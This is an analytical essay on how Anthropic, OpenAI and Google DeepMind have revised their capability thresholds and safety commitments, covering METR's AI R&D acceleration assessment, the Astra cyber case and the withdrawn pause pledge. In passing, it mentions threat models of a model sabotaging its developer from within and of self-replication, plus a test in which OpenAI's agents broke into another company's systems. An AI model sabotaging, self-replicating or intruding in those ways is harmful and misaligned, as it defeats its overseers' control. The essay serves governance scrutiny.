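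METR's figure of 1.9 for the rise in benchmark scores since October 2025, relative to a comparison period beginning in March 2024, comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of a public index. The 95 percent interval is 1.5 to 2.8. METR gave a wider range for the general pace of improvement, and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

This result depends a good deal on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only the public models could explain the data as a single jump when the Mythos model arrived, with no lasting change of pace. The internal models make that explanation hard to sustain, and adding the recent ones raised an earlier estimate of about 1.7 to 1.9.

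The figure falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's older scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The first explanation would weaken the case for a doubling, while the second would leave it mostly intact.

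The estimate is also narrower than the threshold. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's conclusion is about "well-specified tasks", while the policy refers to "aggregate capabilities". Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, similarly cautions that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not carry over to messier work.

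The policy also requires AI to be a plausible cause of much of the speed-up. METR guessed AI accounts for about 80 percent of it, and was confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. METR thought other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

This 80 percent also affects the first half of the test. If a fifth of the extra speed has other causes, then without AI's help Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace, and 1.9 is only about 1.6 times that. The policy requires the company to double both its old rate and the rate it would have had without AI, and it would have come close only on the first. At the top of METR's interval, 2.8, it would just pass. This arithmetic is rough, relies on a figure that METR calls substantially uncertain, and leaves out what the company expects. But it suggests that the July models were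 near the line rather than past it, which fits METR's word "plausible".

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, concluded from the public version and the July policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She interpreted the baseline as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and against that baseline 1.9 is close enough to two to meet the threshold.

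Outsiders can't take the argument much further, because METR was free to share its conclusions about risk but Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them. According to Cotra, the redactions include METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is serious, because a detailed account of how a company doubled its pace would help every competitor, and faster AI development is the danger the threshold is meant to address. It also means that stronger evidence of crossing the threshold is less likely to be made public.

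METR got better terms than in the spring. Anthropic could still remove non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose any removals and whether a finding depended on the missing information. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but gave Anthropic credit for allowing the investigation.

### Two filings within about a week

In the first week of November, Anthropic stated in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold (quoted by Cotra). METR published on November 5. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, a judgment it based on what it expected.

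Anthropic's judgment about its own expectations changed between the two filings, but the policy didn't, and the models can hardly have changed much. The threshold counts expectation, so a company that expects progress to double soon has already met it. The first statement therefore makes sense only if "may" meant that Anthropic thought a doubling possible but did not yet expect it.

The policy doesn't specify how likely or how soon a doubling must be before the company "expects" it. In 2024, someone who thought AI would eventually do most research could already have expected a doubling. A company could also wait until it was nearly certain that its next model would cause one. Both are normal uses of the word, so Anthropic settled the meaning of its own rule when it chose a moment in between. METR's report may have prompted the decision, but the only public evidence for that is the timing.

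Anthropic's phrase in August, "not yet", has the same difficulty. It describes what the company had observed, but it also sounds as if the company expected the capability to arrive.

### Would the 2025 wording have caught it sooner?

The two levels of 2025 give different answers.

Anthropic probably would have met the lower threshold, AI R&D-4, before November. In February, a third of the staff surveyed about Opus 4.6 had at first declined the lowest answer. By the autumn, Claude was writing most of the merged code and staff were reporting a twelvefold speed-up from the best internal model. A model seems to meet the test if a senior researcher can hand it the tasks that once went to a new recruit. A person still chooses the tasks, but entry-level researchers take direction too. One could object that "fully" automating a job is a strict standard, and that staff still do some of the work even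 if they do it twelve times as fast. Nothing published proves that the threshold was met or shows in which month.

The higher level in the 2025 wording may well have been harder to meet than its 2026 successor. It required about 1,000-fold growth in a year, based on the normal 2018–2024 rate of 35-fold a year. The 2026 example uses a normal rate of 9-fold. If that is closer to the recent pace without AI, a company that doubled its progress would achieve 81-fold growth in a year, equal to about a year and a quarter of progress at the 2018–2024 rate. Anthropic could then meet the 2026 wording while falling far short of the 2025 wording. However, the 9-fold figure is only an illustration, and METR's public estimate is in index points, which nobody has converted into effective computing power.

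Removing the lower level made the threshold harder to reach. Many people suspect that every new version did the same, but the other changes may not have. The table lists each change, including the switch from tasks to a survey, which did not change the policy's text.

| Date | Change | Kind | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 (v2.0) | Self-replication becomes a checkpoint, and an AI research threshold appears | Consequence for the first, text for the second | The old level no longer brings in safeguards |
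| March 2025 (v2.1) | Two levels of AI research | Text and consequence | Same two criteria, separate duties |
| Early 2026 | A staff survey takes over from saturated tasks | Test | Unclear |
| February 2026 (v3.0) | Two years of 2018–2024 progress in one; no entry-level level | Text and consequence | Harder |
| April 2026 (v3.1) | Progress, not productivity; a new baseline | Text, to settle a reading | Harder on the first point, perhaps easier on the second |
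| July 2026 (v3.4) | A second baseline; "seems likely to lead" | Text | Harder on paper |
| November 2026 | Anthropic applies "expect" | Reading | Easier than waiting for observation |

### Reading the dates

A critic could find this timing suspicious. Anthropic dropped its lower level two weeks after admitting that it could barely rule that level out, and tightened the remaining one a week before it was next due to apply it. It then gave the public a firmer "no" than it gave its reviewer. Each step has an innocent explanation, but the company wrote the rule, interpreted it, held the evidence and announced the result.

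In Anthropic's favour, it published every version of the policy and logged the changes, including those that look bad. It gave reasons that outsiders can test against examples, such as the one about a hidden slowdown. It also gave METR access and then declared the threshold met, although it could have kept saying "not yet" because METR's central estimate was still slightly below two.

The July revision seems the weakest part of the critic's case. The second baseline matters only if progress without AI would have been slower than before. METR's public figures suggest it would have been slightly faster. If so, the April test was already the stricter of the two, and the new baseline changed nothing. The move from "could lead" to "seems likely to lead" probably didn't change the outcome either, because METR had found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

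Dropping the entry-level test is harder to defend. In the policy, Anthropic attributes the February rewrite to competitors' behaviour and the difficulty of specifying tests and controls in advance. These are reasons to promise less when a model crosses a threshold, or to describe the evidence more loosely, but not to stop asking whether a model can do a junior researcher's job. Anthropic had been asking its own staff that question only weeks before.

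## Biological, cyber and self-improvement thresholds at three developers

Anthropic became subject to its duties on AI research in November 2026 because of what it expected rather than what it had observed. It had shown similar caution about biological weapons on May 22, 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter ASL-3 safeguards without having established that the model needed them. It said it had been able to rule out the relevant danger for every earlier model, but not for this one.

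Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all made some changes that fit the usual suspicion that developers raise a threshold as their models approach it, and some that go the other way.

### Proving a negative

The CBRN-3 threshold covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model meets this threshold if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use such weapons. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic would "act as though the model has surpassed" a threshold unless the company could show that the model was far enough below it.

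Anthropic had adopted this approach in October 2024 to replace safeguards that took effect when a model passed tests named in advance. In a footnote, the company anticipated "a substantial period" in which models would not be demonstrably close to a threshold but Anthropic still couldn't rule out the risk.

Safeguards can be required much earlier if a company must rule out that a model has crossed a threshold than if it must confirm that it has. Suppose evaluators estimate that four successive models have a 2, 15, 60 and 97 percent chance, respectively, of having crossed. If safeguards are required once the company is 95 percent sure that a model has crossed, they start with the fourth model, but if they are required unless it is 95 percent sure that the model hasn't, they start with the second.

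The rule also changes the effect of poor tests. A test that couldn't detect the capability used to delay the duty, whereas an uninformative test now brings it forward. A company that wants to avoid unnecessary safeguards therefore has a reason to build better tests.

The company still chooses how sure it has to be, however, as it did with its lower AI research threshold in February 2026.

### A footnote about insiders

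Eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed what the ASL-3 security standard had to achieve. The standard is meant to stop people from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Of the attackers it covered, it had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning staff working for a foreign government. The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders.

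Anthropic calls any insider "sophisticated" if they have standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access, even if they have no particular skill at theft. The main text lists "internal employees" among the people the standard protects against, but the footnote excludes the employees best placed to steal the weights.

Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's change log. The biological danger it was considering requires many people to use a model without safeguards. It thought this more likely through a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the safeguards on any question, than through theft. It also judged that the few employees who could steal the model didn't significantly affect the risk. For AI research, the danger was mainly that a model would sabotage the company from within, which doesn't require theft.

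The reasoning about jailbreaks is plausible but incomplete. An employee who copied the weights and posted them online would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model. Anthropic can repair a jailbreak, but it could not take back the weights. In Anthropic's defence, its staff need access to do their work, and protecting a company from its own trusted engineers is among the hardest problems in security. But Anthropic's stated reason was that the protection was unnecessary, not that it was too difficult.

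Anthropic called this "a minor revision" on its website. The threshold stayed the same, so the revision counts here as a change in the consequences of reaching it. Within about a week, the company both activated a set of safeguards early and reduced what one of them had to cover.

### Novel weapons, before and after

Anthropic has a separate threshold for help with new kinds of weapons. In March 2025 it set this threshold at the ability to substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. It expected the threshold to require ASL-4, the next tier of safeguards, which it had not yet specified.

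Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) reduced that expectation. For a model past the threshold, the company now plans protections "at least as strong as our ASL-3 protections", extended to more kinds of use, and advice to policymakers. It recommends something closer to the old ASL-4 for the whole industry, with security at about the fourth of five levels drawn up by the research institute RAND, but says it cannot commit to following such recommendations on its own. The same version dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the thresholds.

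In May 2026 Anthropic rewrote the threshold again, but left the planned protections unchanged.

| | February 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | "Significantly" helps | Can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier |
| Whom it helps | For example, "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
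| Expertise it replaces | Not stated | One of a small number of world-leading specialists, perhaps hundreds |
| Scale of harm | "Far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Compared with | Not stated | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

The change in the first row makes the threshold harder to meet, because a model can help a specialist a great deal without being able to replace one. The change in the fourth row makes it easier to meet, because a weapon no longer has to be far worse than COVID-19. The net effect is unclear and would depend on the model. A model that speeds up experts but can't replace them might have met the February wording but not the May wording.

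The fixed comparison with 2023 is an improvement, because every release can look harmless if a company compares each model only with what is already available. If five successive models each raise a team's chance of success by 4 points, comparing each one with its predecessor never shows an increase of more than 4 points, while comparing the fifth with a fixed baseline shows all 20.

Anthropic said the rewrite was meant to "better track the threat model of concern". This explanation is much less informative than the one it gave for the July change to the AI research threshold. An outsider can't tell which models the old wording would have caught by mistake, or whether Anthropic had one of its own models in mind.

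### Four levels become two

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four risk categories: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI rated a model's risk in each category as low, medium, high or critical, once before safeguards and once after. It could release the model only if every rating after safeguards was medium or below, and could develop it further only if every such rating was high or below.

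OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) replaced the original framework in April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) noted that this was the framework's first change. The three remaining categories were biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, each with only two levels. High means that a model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical means that it opens a route without precedent.

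OpenAI said it dropped the lower two levels because they "were not operationally involved" in its work. This is odd, since "medium" had been the highest level at which it would release a model. OpenAI probably said this because no model had yet exceeded that level, so nobody had needed to enforce the limit.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above medium risk, and would now consider releasing one with critical risk if a rival already had. It also reported that safety experts were divided over the changes. This account slightly overstates the contrast, because the old limit applied to risk after safeguards. Even in 2023, OpenAI could have released a dangerous model if safeguards had reduced its risk to medium. For such models, the standard changed from a medium rating to safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. To use the rival clause,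 OpenAI must confirm that the rival lacks comparable safeguards, announce its own adjustment, avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk and stay more protective than the rival. Even so, the clause lets OpenAI lower its standard in response to a competitor, which the 2023 framework did not.

OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a new list of research categories, which it studies without attaching the same duties. It removed persuasion from the framework, arguing that the problem needs solutions from society as a whole and doesn't meet the framework's definition of severe harm. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

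Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, replied that the need for a response from society doesn't relieve OpenAI of responsibility. The objection is strongest for Critical, the top level of the 2023 scale, which described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. A chatbot that writes good campaign leaflets is far below the threshold for severe harm, but it is hard to see how a model at the Critical level would stay below that threshold.

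The 2025 version still appears to be in force. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) said it "remains the foundation" of its approach, while publishing a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European rules. OpenAI notes in the second document that the two may define catastrophic risk differently, so whether a model poses a "catastrophic" risk may depend on which framework is used.

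### Self-improvement at five times the pace

The 2025 framework separated self-improvement from the broader category of autonomy and rewrote both levels.

| Level | December 2023, model autonomy | April 2025, AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| High | Does open-ended, novel machine-learning work on a production codebase that is a significant step towards self-improvement | Has the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
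| Critical | Does AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding and confirming a twofold gain in computing efficiency; or survives and copies itself in the wild; or can steal itself past current security | Is a superhuman research scientist; or brings about a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

At the High level, the test for self-improvement changed from what a model can do to how much it helps the developer's staff. Neither test is clearly harder to meet, but a High rating now requires less of the developer. In 2023, a High rating blocked release until safeguards lowered it to Medium, whereas the 2025 version requires only stronger security for High self-improvement.

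OpenAI's Critical level became much harder to meet. In 2023, a single twofold efficiency gain found without human help could have been enough. The 2025 wording requires a sustained fivefold speedup in research, whereas Anthropic's research threshold is a doubling. OpenAI's example is the step from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks. Three months at that pace would produce about three new generations of models before the test was met and OpenAI's promise to halt development applied.

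OpenAI calls the fivefold speed-up a "lagging indicator" and pairs it with a leading indicator, the superhuman research scientist. The leading indicator should give an earlier warning, but the framework contains no test for it. OpenAI also promised extra safeguards for models it forecasts will reach Critical, which helps if its forecasts are accurate.

The same revision made the cyber thresholds easier to meet. In 2023 a model could reach Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects", which probably no person or machine could do. In 2025 OpenAI changed the phrase to "in many hardened real-world critical systems". A second route to Critical, through new strategies for attacking well-defended targets, stayed almost the same. OpenAI lowered the threshold well before it had a model that could reach it, and the change made a difference 16 months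 later.

### Treated as High

In July 2025 OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, as High for biological and chemical risk. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm, and described the classification as a precaution. It treated GPT-5 the same way a month later. In February 2026 GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution, because the company couldn't rule the capability out.

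Anthropic had written this kind of caution into its policy. OpenAI's framework only requires the company to start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, and leaves the decision on whether it has crossed to a judgment based on all the evidence. OpenAI therefore took a precaution that its framework didn't require. That makes the precaution more creditable, but also easier to abandon, because OpenAI could drop it without publicly editing the framework.

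The GPT-5.3-Codex release also led to a dispute about which safeguards High cyber capability required. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of skipping safeguards against misalignment (the model itself taking harmful actions). The framework lists these safeguards for large-scale internal use of any model with High cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had intended the safeguards only for models that can also work alone for long periods.

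The text partly supports both sides. The list of safeguards does not mention long-range autonomy, but the accompanying description of the risk refers to cyber capability "in conjunction with" it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, had listed this requirement with the word "probably" after it. OpenAI resolved the ambiguity in its own favour once it had a model for which the answer mattered.

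Precautionary labels have a drawback even when a company applies them generously. Labeling a model "treated as High" lets the company add safeguards without ever saying whether the model has the capability. The public gets the protection but doesn't learn whether the threshold was in the right place, and users may face refusals that a better test would have shown were unnecessary.

### Astra and the missing standard

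On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, then in development, had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI had come to this conclusion the night before. Twenty-five days later, its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold.

In one case, a replacement test supported the original result, contrary to the usual story about replaced tests. Astra scored 100 percent on a public benchmark, but OpenAI worried that the model may have seen some of the answers in training. Rather than dismiss the score, OpenAI built a new set of 20 more recent problems, and Astra still did far better than its predecessor.

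Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI had to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard, but the framework didn't include such a standard. OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, and it didn't do so in time.

OpenAI decided on the safeguards as it went. In August it paused only the work on Astra that didn't meet its new security controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week stop to some training and a longer hold on the largest planned run. The two-week stop followed a test in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Astra was not involved. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28 and released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 with restricted access to its most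 advanced cyber abilities, according to the September 1 post and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra on August 7 and not resumed until it had a Critical standard. OpenAI could answer that the new controls were that standard, or that the duty to halt began only with the firm finding on September 1. The second answer would mean that "cannot rule out" triggered some of OpenAI's duties but not the duty to halt development.

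Still, OpenAI took on considerable burdens by applying a label that it could have postponed. It delayed parts of its flagship model and estimated that monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. It went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published later in September, arguing that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier training run of this kind. It said it was working on a framework to codify the practice.

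### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, defines critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. In its tests, the company sets an alert threshold below each level so that it has time to prepare before a model reaches that level.

In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but had not reached the critical level. Google thought a later version might reach it within months, and said it had sped up its work on safeguards. That August, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think passed the alert threshold for CBRN weapons.

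An alert gives a company more notice than a rule based on what the company can't rule out, but it requires less of the company. The second of the four models in the example would trigger Google's alert and start preparations, whereas Anthropic's rule would require the safeguards to be in place. A series of models could fall between the alert and the critical level for a long time, and nothing would force a decision.

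Google also reworded the levels. In 2024, a model reached the lower biological level if it could help a non-expert develop known threats. By the third version, in September 2025, it had to give actors with low to medium resources help that would lead to additional "expected harm" on a severe scale. Expected harm is the chance of an event multiplied by its size, so it depends partly on how many people would try. No test of a model can measure that number, so the result depends more on the judgment of whoever makes the estimate.

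The level for speeding up AI research moved against the precautionary trend. The first version covered a model that *could* significantly accelerate research, with a threefold rise in the pace of algorithmic progress as an example. The third covers a model that *has been used* to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past, so the level can't be reached until the acceleration has happened. The third version also added a level for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion.

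### The revisions by direction

| Developer and date | Revision | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| **Duty arrives sooner or covers more** | | |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Must show that a model is far enough below a threshold | Text |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Critical cyber: "all software projects" becomes "many" hardened systems | Text |
| OpenAI, from July 2025 | Treats models as High when it can't rule it out | Reading |
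| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Adds harmful manipulation | Text |
| **Duty arrives later or covers less** | | |
| All three, October 2024 to April 2025 | Self-replication stops triggering safeguards by itself | Text and consequence |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Persuasion and nuclear weapons lose their thresholds | Text |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Critical self-improvement needs a sustained fivefold speed-up or a superhuman researcher | Text |
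| Anthropic, May 2025 | Security standard excludes more insiders | Consequence |
| Google DeepMind, by September 2025 | AI research: "could" becomes "has been used" | Text |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Novel weapons: expected ASL-4 becomes at least ASL-3 | Consequence |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Misalignment safeguards only for models that are also autonomous | Reading |
| **Mixed** | | |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Novel weapons: must replace a specialist, but for a smaller catastrophe | Text |

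Counting the rows would be misleading because some matter much more than others. The burden of proof Anthropic accepted in 2024 applied to all its thresholds, while OpenAI's reading of one safeguard affected a few models.

Within about six months, all three developers decided that a model's ability to copy itself was not enough to require safeguards. Of the changes in the table, this one is the hardest to explain by any one developer's self-interest. The developers may have learned the same thing from similar tests. But they also read one another's policies, and OpenAI's 2025 framework credits Anthropic and Meta with ideas, so the three decisions are not independent evidence that the change was right.

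Anthropic's two steps in May 2025 suggest a less flattering reason for precaution. A company can more easily treat a threshold as crossed if the resulting requirements are lighter, and the insider footnote made ASL-3 easier to meet just before Anthropic activated it. Nothing published shows that one decision depended on the other. Astra is some evidence against suspecting companies of this in general, because OpenAI declared it Critical when doing so was burdensome and nobody outside the company had the test results.

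## Whether a commitment survives a revised definition

OpenAI promised in 2025 to halt development of any Critical model. When Astra became one, OpenAI decided for itself what halting meant. A sceptic could say that every such promise will end the same way, because the company making the promise also controls its terms.

These promises go back to 2023, when Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the idea of a responsible scaling policy. Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, joined the company in January 2025 and led the February 2026 rewrite of its policy, which he defends in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Readers' comments there quote an earlier report, in which his if-then commitments included delaying a model, if necessary, until its safeguards were ready. People who disagreed about when a capability would arrive could still agree on what should happen if it did, but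 the promise then depends heavily on how the capability is defined.

The sceptical argument runs as follows:

1. A commitment binds its author only if the author can't choose whether the condition holds.
2. AI developers can rewrite the conditions in their own safety policies.
3. They tend to do so as the capability arrives, when keeping the commitment becomes expensive.
4. So the commitments don't bind them.

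The conclusion needs only the first two premises. The third explains why the power to rewrite matters in practice.

### Wise to make, unwise to keep

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained in 1977 why even a well-meaning government may not keep its word. Suppose a government wants nobody to live on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never build flood defences there. If people build houses anyway, the government's best choice is then to protect them. People who foresee this ignore the announcement and build. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent, because the best policy to announce isn't the best one to carry out later, even though the government's goals haven't changed and it has learned nothing new.

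A promise to pause AI development can have the same structure. Suppose the promise brings a developer benefits worth 10 in recruits, goodwill and influence over regulation. There is a one-in-five chance that the developer will have to pause, and it would lose 30 by doing so. The expected loss is 6, so even a developer that fully intends to keep its word gains by making the promise. But once the pause is required, the developer would lose 30 by keeping the promise and only about 8, in reputation, by breaking it, so an outsider who knew these figures would never have believed the promise.

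However, the same developer would keep any promise that required it to give up less than 8. It is better to ask how much a commitment can make its author give up than to treat binding as all or nothing, as the sceptic does.

### Judging one's own condition

The first premise is too strong. In 1958 the Supreme Court of California considered a contract to buy land for a shopping centre that depended on the buyer getting leases "satisfactory" to him. The court held that the buyer had made a real promise because he had to judge the leases in good faith, rejecting the seller's argument that a buyer who judges his own condition has promised nothing. No court enforces a developer's safety policy in this way, but an outsider with access can still check whether the developer judged honestly, as METR did with Anthropic's staff survey. A commitment is much weaker when nobody can check this.

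A developer can rewrite its own commitments, though doing so takes some effort. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Karnofsky began pushing for the February 2026 version a year earlier, and says that "we can revise anytime" isn't remotely accurate.

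Kydland and Prescott wanted economic rules to change slowly, and suggested a two-year delay before new ones took effect. Anthropic's process has no such delay. Its 2025 policy required the company to publish a new version before any change took effect, and the February 2026 version allows it to publish on the same day the change takes effect. Even a one-month delay would have prevented the July revision of the research threshold from applying to models from the following week.

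According to Karnofsky, the old policy did make Anthropic do some things. He believes its models resist jailbreaks on biological and chemical weapons better than they would have without the policy. That work needed help from many teams with other priorities, and a public goal gave staff a reason to complain when somebody put it at risk. This is an insider's account, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that about ten hours of effort would still break basically any model, though he had spent only about five hours thinking about the question and said he might be wrong. Even if he is right, the policy may have changed what the company worked on without achieving much security.

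### Why revisions bunch together

The third premise describes a real pattern, but honest learning would produce it too. Until a model comes close to a threshold, nobody has much evidence about whether the tests measure the danger. Anthropic's first policy planned for revision at that point. If a model triggered a test, the company would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If so, it would write new tests, update the policy through the board and continue.

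The direction of the changes seems more informative than their timing, but it is weaker evidence than people might expect. Suppose an evasive developer loosens its policy in 90 percent of revisions and an honest one in 50 percent. The evasive developer is then about twice as likely to loosen its policy in exactly four of five revisions (33 percent against 16). But an honest developer that deliberately set its first tests low would also loosen them more often than not. If it did so in 70 percent of revisions, the probability of four loosenings in five would be 36 percent, and the count would barely help an observer distinguish it from the evasive developer. Anthropic deliberately set its first tests low to give a warning before a model became dangerous.

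Keeping a definition fixed can also hold a developer to worse tests. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required tests every three months, and the company later found that this made teams test often instead of testing well. In its review of the first year, it admitted finishing one round three days late, which it said had improved the results. Version 2.0 changed the interval to six months.

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow offered a general way to think about this choice in 1992. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, settles what the law requires before anyone acts, while a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, leaves most of that to be decided afterwards. Rules take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so rules are worth writing for conduct that happens often and in much the same way. A developer crosses each capability threshold once,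 in new circumstances, which favours a standard.

Anthropic has moved in that direction. In 2023 it set a pass mark on a list of tasks, and in 2026 it recommended that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become much more likely. Kaplow assumed that a court or an agency would apply the standard, but at Anthropic the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate. Mowshowitz objects to this arrangement in the second part of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and adds that even someone who trusts Anthropic to judge its own arguments may not trust its rivals to judge theirs. Anthropic largely concedes this, writing that third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are good enough.

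### The pause that Anthropic withdrew

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its 2023 commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safeguards fell behind its models. This is the clearest change to a commitment in any of these policies. The table shows three versions of the promise.

| | September 2023 | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic stops | Whenever its models outrun its safeguards | When a model in training is as capable as one that needs ASL-3 security, until that security is ready | When it clearly leads, or when every relevant rival has strong safeguards and it has yet to match them |
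| If rivals press on | No exception short of an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rogue state | It may lower its safeguards, but must admit the overall risk and press the US government to act | No promise to stop |
| Preparation | Plans and finances that could support a pause | Tells people inside the company that pauses may happen | None stated |

The conditions in the last column apply only to models past the research threshold, and Anthropic expects that it often won't know enough about its rivals to tell whether those conditions hold. The first condition also lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

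Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. The danger to the world depends on all developers, so if only the careful ones stop, the careless ones set the pace and the careful ones can no longer do useful safety research. The company wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. In a *TIME* interview that Futurism quotes, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

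The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023. In a footnote to its first policy, Anthropic said it would not count other companies' models when judging the risk from its own, because that could start a "race to the bottom". Karnofsky himself says that the poor prospects for regulation were not recent news in 2026, and that the rewrite was mainly meant to fix design flaws. Judged on the competitive reason alone, the change looks like time inconsistency. The promise was attractive when Anthropic would not have to keep it soon and became unattractive as that time approached, although Anthropic had known about its competitors from the start.

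Karnofsky also gives a reason that Anthropic could only have learned from experience. He had once imagined a fairly clear line at which a developer would discover danger and could persuade others of it. But Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 safeguards because it couldn't rule out the biological risk, and more than nine months later, despite a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks that if a company paused in this "grey zone", it would appear to be raising a false alarm and its rivals would carry on.

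Karnofsky's other argument is about definitions. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced a pause or slowdown, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the capability, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. A severe consequence can therefore distort the judgment of whether a threshold has been met, and Anthropic did declare its research threshold met nine months after removing the most severe consequence. A critic known as aysja replied, in Mowshowitz's summary, that if Anthropic can't trust itself to measure capabilities that might trigger a pause, its experiment in governing itself has failed. That reply seems right, and Karnofsky's observation is a better argument for having someone else do the measuring than for dropping the pause.

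Williams and Freund, who analysed the change for the research institute GovAI, disliked it at first but came to accept it. They point out that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not keep up, whereas now it starts from weaker future safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic kept all the protections already in place. Williams and Freund saw three options for the company: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception for rivals, or drop it openly. They thought the last was best, and had already considered a pause unlikely.

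Their conclusion depends on that last judgment. If Anthropic was never going to pause, the public lost little except a false belief. But even a promise that a company will probably break has some value, because breaking it embarrasses the company and draws attention. METR's original proposal relied on this. A developer that went ahead because of its rivals would have had to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Under the February policy, Anthropic can proceed by publishing a report that explains its reasoning, with approval from the board and the Trust if the argument relies heavily on what rivals are doing. Williams and Freund agree that such a report would not cause the same reaction as a pause. They also worry that other companies will imitate the change, since 11 had adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic's.

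### Who relied on it

Aysja wrote that people had made career decisions because of the promise. Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. The first part of Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reproduces an exchange in which the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger scolded a critic for calling the conditions for a pause unclear, and said they were "very clear". Hubinger now replies that he was describing where the lines were and had not said that they would never change. Karnofsky accepts that the complaints probably have some truth to them, but has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom.

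The best evidence of a promise is in Anthropic's publications. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, the company said it was "unilaterally adopting" its policy and called the commitment to pause perhaps its most notable aspect. The statement mentioned no exception for competitors. In the policy itself, Anthropic warned of changes but expected most updates "to be incremental", such as adding a level or adjusting a test. Someone who read both documents in 2023 could reasonably have expected the pause to survive, regardless of what employees said informally.

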